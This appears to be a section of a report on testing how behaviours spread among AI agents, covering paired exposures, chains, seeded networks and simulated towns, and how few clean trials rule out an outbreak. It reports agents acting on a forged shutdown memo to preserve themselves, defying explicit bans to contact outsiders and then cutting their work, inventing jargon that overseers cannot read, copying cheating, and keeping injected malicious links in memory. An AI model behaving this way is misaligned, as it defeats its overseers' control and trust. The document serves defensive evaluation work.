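Before releasing a system, testers can estimate how far a behaviour is likely to spread, but they need more than one kind of test because each design in this table measures something the others don't.

| Test | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a single agent | Resistance to an attacker | Any other agent |
| Paired exposure | Adoption probability, *q* | How often exposure happens, and whether adopters pass the behaviour on |
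| Multi-hop chain | Chance of transmission at each hop | How many others each carrier meets |
| Seeded network | *R*, how unevenly carriers spread the behaviour, and the final share of carriers | Contact patterns that the testers did not build |
| Sweep over group sizes | Sizes and mixes at which a group's behaviour changes | The route by which a behaviour travels |
| Long-running simulated world | Delayed and unexpected effects | How often they happen, unless testers repeat the run |

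### One agent, then two

The injection rates that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their 2026 models, described at the start, come from attacks on a single agent. These tests are easy to repeat across many systems. *OpenART* (2026) covers 75 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, and attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time overall. The model accounted for 73.6% of the variation in success rates and the software for 25.2%, so a rate measured with one piece of software may not hold when the same model runs in another.

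One of these programs, Aider, consistently completed the fewest ordinary tasks, and the study warns readers to interpret Aider's attack results with this in mind. An agent that often fails at ordinary tasks may also fail at the attacker's task, and that failure is easy to mistake for resistance. Tests of spread have the same problem, so they need ordinary tasks as a control.

A *paired exposure* test gives an agent the same task with and without another agent's behaviour in its context. The difference between the results shows the effect of the exposure. Wu and colleagues compared direct requests with unfinished histories, keeping the model, tools, starting state and prohibited action the same so that only the form of the exposure changed.

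Such a test measures $q$ for one form of exposure. Covering a whole deployment requires separate pairs for a colleague's request, a colleague's accepted work, an unfinished job and a visible majority, because models that resisted one of these often gave in to another. The test also forces the exposure, since Wu and colleagues put the history directly into the agent's context, while a deployed agent might never open the file that contains it. They caution that messages agents exchange naturally may also differ from the test's in authority, format and content.

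### Chains and networks

In a multi-hop chain, the tester plants only the first copy, and each later agent receives what the previous one produced. This shows whether agents that adopt the behaviour pass it on and how it changes along the way. Results for the first hop need to be reported separately, because the tester wrote the text that causes it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* separates assistants that read the planted document from those that read a document written by another assistant.

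A chain alone can't be used to estimate $R$, because the tester sets the number of meetings. A seeded network also shows how often agents meet. The tester gives a population of agents realistic tasks, plants the behaviour in a few of them and records which agents adopt it and from whom.

The result then depends on the contacts the tester chose. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants received an average of 1.2 documents from others at the lightest workload and 4.6 at the heaviest. Even if every reader adopted the goal, the average assistant at the lightest workload could convert only about 1.2 others. The researchers arranged the contacts so that outbreaks would neither die out immediately nor reach everyone. This makes models easier to compare, but it also means the final reach of 60–80% with GPT-5.6 Luna is not a forecast for a real company.

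The planted text needs as much care as the network. The researchers developed theirs on 12 simulated groups, searching for a text on six and checking it on the other six. They then tested it, unchanged, on groups and goals not used in the search. A text tested only on the groups used to tune it could look more contagious than it is, because it might suit those groups in particular.

A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. The search for Luna took 4,002 trial runs, so a tester who gave up after 1,000 might have recorded the model as immune. A report that no text spread is informative only if it also states how hard the testers looked.

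### Larger groups

A test on ten agents may not predict how a network of 1,000 will behave. In the naming games described earlier, small groups often split between two outcomes while large groups nearly always reached the same one. A sweep repeats the test at several network sizes to find the sizes at which such changes happen.

Willis and colleagues propose their method as a pre-deployment test for developers. For each model and game, they combined the model's collective and selfish strategies in varying proportions and drew 200 random groups for each mix, at group sizes of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They argue that a model's collective strategies should at least produce good results when they are in the majority. Ideally, results should decline gradually as the selfish share grows. If they collapse suddenly at a certain share, an operator would know that a small change in how people use the model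 could have a large effect.

The method takes little compute because the models write their programs before the games begin and don't need to be called again during play. Testers can also read the strategies before anyone uses them. To compare how the programs behave, the researchers ran each one against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a seven-round game with four players, which gave 5,461 situations.

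But fixed programs that exchange no messages can't persuade or teach one another. The sweep can show that a large group will ruin a shared resource, but a tester still needs chains or networks to find out whether a behaviour passes between the group's members.

### Sixteen days in a simulated town

Some effects take days to appear. To study them, the start-up Emergence AI built a simulated town where agents work, vote, use real news and have persistent memories. The company's paper, *Emergence World*, contrasts the town with Smallville, an earlier Stanford simulation limited to 48-hour windows.

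In the company's first test, each world ran on a different model for up to 15 days. According to Euronews (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agents committed over 680 crimes in 15 days, while Grok 4.1 agents committed 183 in the four days before they all died. Both groups committed about 45 crimes a day. GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two crimes, but they died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive. As with Aider, their low count may reflect inactivity rather than good behaviour.

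*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that Emergence AI released a follow-up, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. According to a more detailed account in Inc. Russia, it had eight worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed several. Most ran for 16 days and the mixed world ran for 21, but the Grok world ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy.

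Between days four and seven, the researchers sent agents links to a malicious page, first from an unknown sender and then apparently from a neighbour. In a third wave, they put the malicious instructions directly into messages. In all seven surviving worlds, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. But some kept interacting with the content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried the stored link again. Techno-Science notes that a check immediately after the attack could have made the problem look solved.

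The delay could be much longer in agents that run for many sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of single agents with persistent memory, traces an instruction that entered an agent's memory from an email in the first session. Before session 20, the memory software still supplied it at the top of the list of memories. In another case, the software retrieved 12 harmless facts and then added seven past episodes linked to them, one of which contained the planted content. A tester who checked only the 12 facts would have missed it. To decide whether an agent has recovered, testers need to inspect everything its software loads into the context.

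On day ten of Emergence World 2, all the agents received a forged memo from the town's administrator. According to Inc. Russia, the memo claimed that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In every world, some agents acted on the claim before any had verified it. The Gemini agents passed a law to preserve their heritage within 78 minutes. In the DeepSeek world, several agents did check and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. A tester who recorded only whether the group eventually discovered the truth would have counted this as a recovery.

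The Claude world provides an unplanned test of recovery, and it shows that ending one unwanted behaviour can lead to another. Its agents decided to contact people outside the simulation, divided up the work and received replies from four real people. The agents continued with the plan through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt. When the researchers finally blocked the contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and their messages to one another fell by about 81%, although their instructions told them to keep working.

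Emergence AI ran each world only once, understandably, since the experiment used over 850,000 model calls. But if something happens in a single run, its true frequency could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. The results show that a stored link can resurface days later, but not how often it would. Differences between the worlds could also be partly luck, since one early event can change how a whole town develops.

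Live settings are more realistic than scripted tests but harder to control. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had persistent memories and could communicate by email and Discord. Their methods included impersonation and planted files. This kind of exploration is good for finding failures that nobody thought to script, but without a fixed number of trials, it doesn't give a failure rate. Ongoing projects such as the AI Village could track how a harmless planted phrase spreads over months. According to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day, with a shared chat, email and documents.

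### Unfamiliar partners

The mixed world in Emergence World 2 also showed how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the agents around it. Inc. Russia reports that some agents committed dozens or hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day among copies of themselves, but almost stopped when they lived with other models. Grok agents remained more prone to violent or unlawful acts than the others. In this case, a test among copies would have overstated how badly several of the models behaved in mixed groups.

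*Melting Pot*, which Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, made an early case for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. It was designed for agents that learn by trial and error, before language-model agents became common. A developer trains a group of agents together, and testers then place them among agents they have never met. Its more than 80 test scenarios covered problems such as sharing resources and returning favours, and they exposed weaknesses that training performance had not revealed.

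Willis and colleagues, including Leibo, extend this kind of testing to language models. When they vary group size, they mix strategies from only one model at a time. Models from different developers interact only in the simulation of users copying one another. Neither method introduces a behaviour and tracks whether it spreads. To test spread between unfamiliar models, a tester would introduce the behaviour in one model within a population of others, then reverse the roles by introducing it in the others, because a model that resists its partners' influence may still influence them.

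### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent sees a colleague cheat in 60 independent trials and never copies it. If its true adoption probability is $q$, the chance of 60 refusals in a row is $(1-q)^{60}$. That chance is 5% when $q$ is about 4.9%, so the tester can rule out higher values with 95% confidence but can't rule out lower ones. For $n$ clean trials, the upper limit is

$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

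With 60 trials, $3/n$ is 5%. If each carrier exposes 25 other agents, $R$ could still be $25 \times 0.05 = 1.25$, which is enough for an outbreak.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials in Vaid's experiments, which puts the upper limit on its cheating rate at about 3.6%. That rules out an $R$ above 1 only if a carrier exposes fewer than about 28 others. If one agent had cheated, the limit would have been 5.5%, and a carrier could have exposed only about 18 others before $R$ might exceed 1.

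The number of clean trials needed is therefore about three times the reach. To rule out an $R$ above 1, a tester needs 29 clean trials at a reach of 10, 299 at a reach of 100, and nearly 3,600 at a reach of 1,200, which is roughly the number of agents on the message board in the Hugging Face intrusion. Running that many trials is feasible for a short coding task but expensive for one that takes an agent several hours. Below a certain $q$, limiting the reach is easier than proving that the reach is safe.

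### Trials that are not independent

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Unsatz* (2026) measured this in a test of scientific discovery. The second run had the same outcome as the first on 88% of problems for the DeepSeek and Gemini agents and on 78% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Independent runs with the same success rates would have matched on only about 66% and 51%, respectively.

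This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two runs on the same problem. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for the number of independent trials that such data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per problem and $\rho$ the correlation. If 60 clean trials consist of ten scenarios run six times each, and $\rho$ is 0.6, they are worth only 15 independent trials. The upper limit on $q$ then rises from 4.9% to about 18%, and with 25 contacts $R$ could be as high as 4.5. Cheating may be more or less consistent than success at science problems, so a tester would need to measure $\rho$ for the behaviour in question.

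Sixty different scenarios run once each would give a better estimate of the average. Repeating a scenario is still useful for finding weaknesses that all copies of a model share.

Vaid's networks show why it can be misleading to count each agent as an independent trial. On one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which would put the upper limit on the cheating rate at 0.1% if the agents were independent. On the other problem, 30% cheated after three rounds, and nobody could have predicted this by testing more agents on the first problem.

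All the carriers at hop ten may have received the behaviour through one carrier at hop three. If that carrier reworded it persuasively, it becomes more likely to spread in every later meeting. Error bars based on the 20 meetings at one hop treat those meetings as independent, so they understate how much another chain might differ. To measure that variation, testers have to repeat the whole chain from the start and compare the chains.

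If ten separate networks with one seed each produce no outbreak, the chance that a seed starts one could still be as high as 26%, however many agents each network contains. The number of seeds a tester needs depends on how unevenly carriers spread the behaviour. At $R = 2$, two seeds in separate networks give at least a 95% chance of seeing an outbreak if the number of new adopters per carrier follows a Poisson distribution. For the same chance, the tester needs five seeds if the dispersion is $k = 1$ and 26 if it is $k = 0.1$.

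### What counts as adoption

The studies described earlier defined spread differently, from clear advocacy in a memory file to a completed prohibited action, and the choice of definition can change the estimate as much as the choice of model. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' tests with restricted commands, a judge that looked only for harmful actions would have put $q$ at zero, although agents still passed the behaviour on 70% of the time. A judge that counted every agent that mentioned the behaviour would overestimate spread, because it would include agents that were warning other agents. Testers can avoid both errors by recording separately whether an agent stored the behaviour, acted on it and passed it on.

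Language models often do the judging, and their errors matter most when adoption is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real adoptions and wrongly flags 2% of clean agents. If nobody adopts the behaviour, the judge will still report a $q$ of about 2%, and with a reach of 50 that would give an $R$ of 1. If $a$ is the share of real adoptions that the judge catches and $b$ the share of clean agents it flags, the corrected estimate is

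$$q = \frac{q_{\text{reported}}-b}{a-b}.$$

A reported rate of 5% would then mean a true rate of about 3.8%. Missed cases also make a result of zero adoptions weaker evidence. If a judge has no false positives but detects only 80% of adoptions, finding none in 60 independent trials puts the upper limit on $q$ at about 6.1% instead of 4.9%.

To find $a$ and $b$, people have to score a sample of the same material, which may not always be possible. In Emergence World 2, for example, agents developed their own jargon. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that researchers could not understand nearly 55% of messages in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world, but usually under 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. Where people can't read the messages, it is safer to score records of actions and changed files.

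The jargon also shows that a tester can study spread without planting anything harmful. One agent began repeating the phrase "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no act went unpunished. Others adopted it, and agents used it almost 5,000 times in 16 days. Such an odd phrase is easy to trace to its first user. But with ten agents in a world, very few adoptions can produce thousands of uses, so a tester would count each agent's first use and check what that agent had read beforehand.

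### A protocol with four separate results

A tester can combine these designs to report reach, adoption, onward transmission and recovery separately. The tester measures reach first, which requires no harmful behaviour. They run the planned deployment on ordinary tasks, add a harmless random marker to each agent's output, and log which other sessions read it. Markers can also reveal unintended channels, and Wu and colleagues used three markers to confirm the path between containers in their audit. The tester should keep counting the sessions that read an agent's output for as long as the agent's files remain in circulation, even after the agent is reset.

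To measure adoption, the tester runs paired exposures on every combination of model and software in the deployment, using many scenarios and each relevant form of exposure. Agents that time out or fail at the ordinary task need a separate category so that they aren't counted as resistant.

To measure onward transmission, the tester returns the agents that adopted the behaviour to ordinary work alongside clean agents, without prompting them to mention it. The tester then records how many of them expose a clean agent to the behaviour and whether that agent adopts it.

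Recovery takes the longest to measure. The tester removes the source, then rechecks the adopters over several days and resets, counting agents that corrected themselves separately from those an operator reset. The checks have to continue for some time after the behaviour seems to have gone, as the stored link showed.

The results can then be multiplied. Suppose the logs show that a carrier's output reaches 30 others before someone resets it and removes its files. In tests, 40 of 100 adopters put the behaviour into their output, and 6 of 100 exposed agents adopted it. The estimate is

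$$R = 30 \times 0.40 \times 0.06 = 0.72.$$

A hundred trials of each kind are too few to rule out an outbreak here, even though this result looks safe. The upper 95% limits are 48.7% for passing the behaviour on and 11.5% for adopting it, and if both rates were at their limits, $R$ would be about 1.7. That figure is cautious, because both rates are unlikely to be that high.

Testers can check the calculation by seeding a network with the behaviour. If the behaviour spreads faster than the product predicts, the most susceptible agents may also have the widest reach, or agents may be more likely to adopt a behaviour when several colleagues show it.

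Separate results also show who has to repeat which test. An operator that opens a shared folder to more agents changes their reach, and can remeasure reach without rerunning the adoption tests. A developer that releases a new model changes adoption and onward transmission, but usually can't know how customers will connect their agents. The developer could still state in the system card the greatest reach at which its tests rule out an $R$ above 1. For Claude Opus 5.5 on Vaid's task, that would be about 28 agents.
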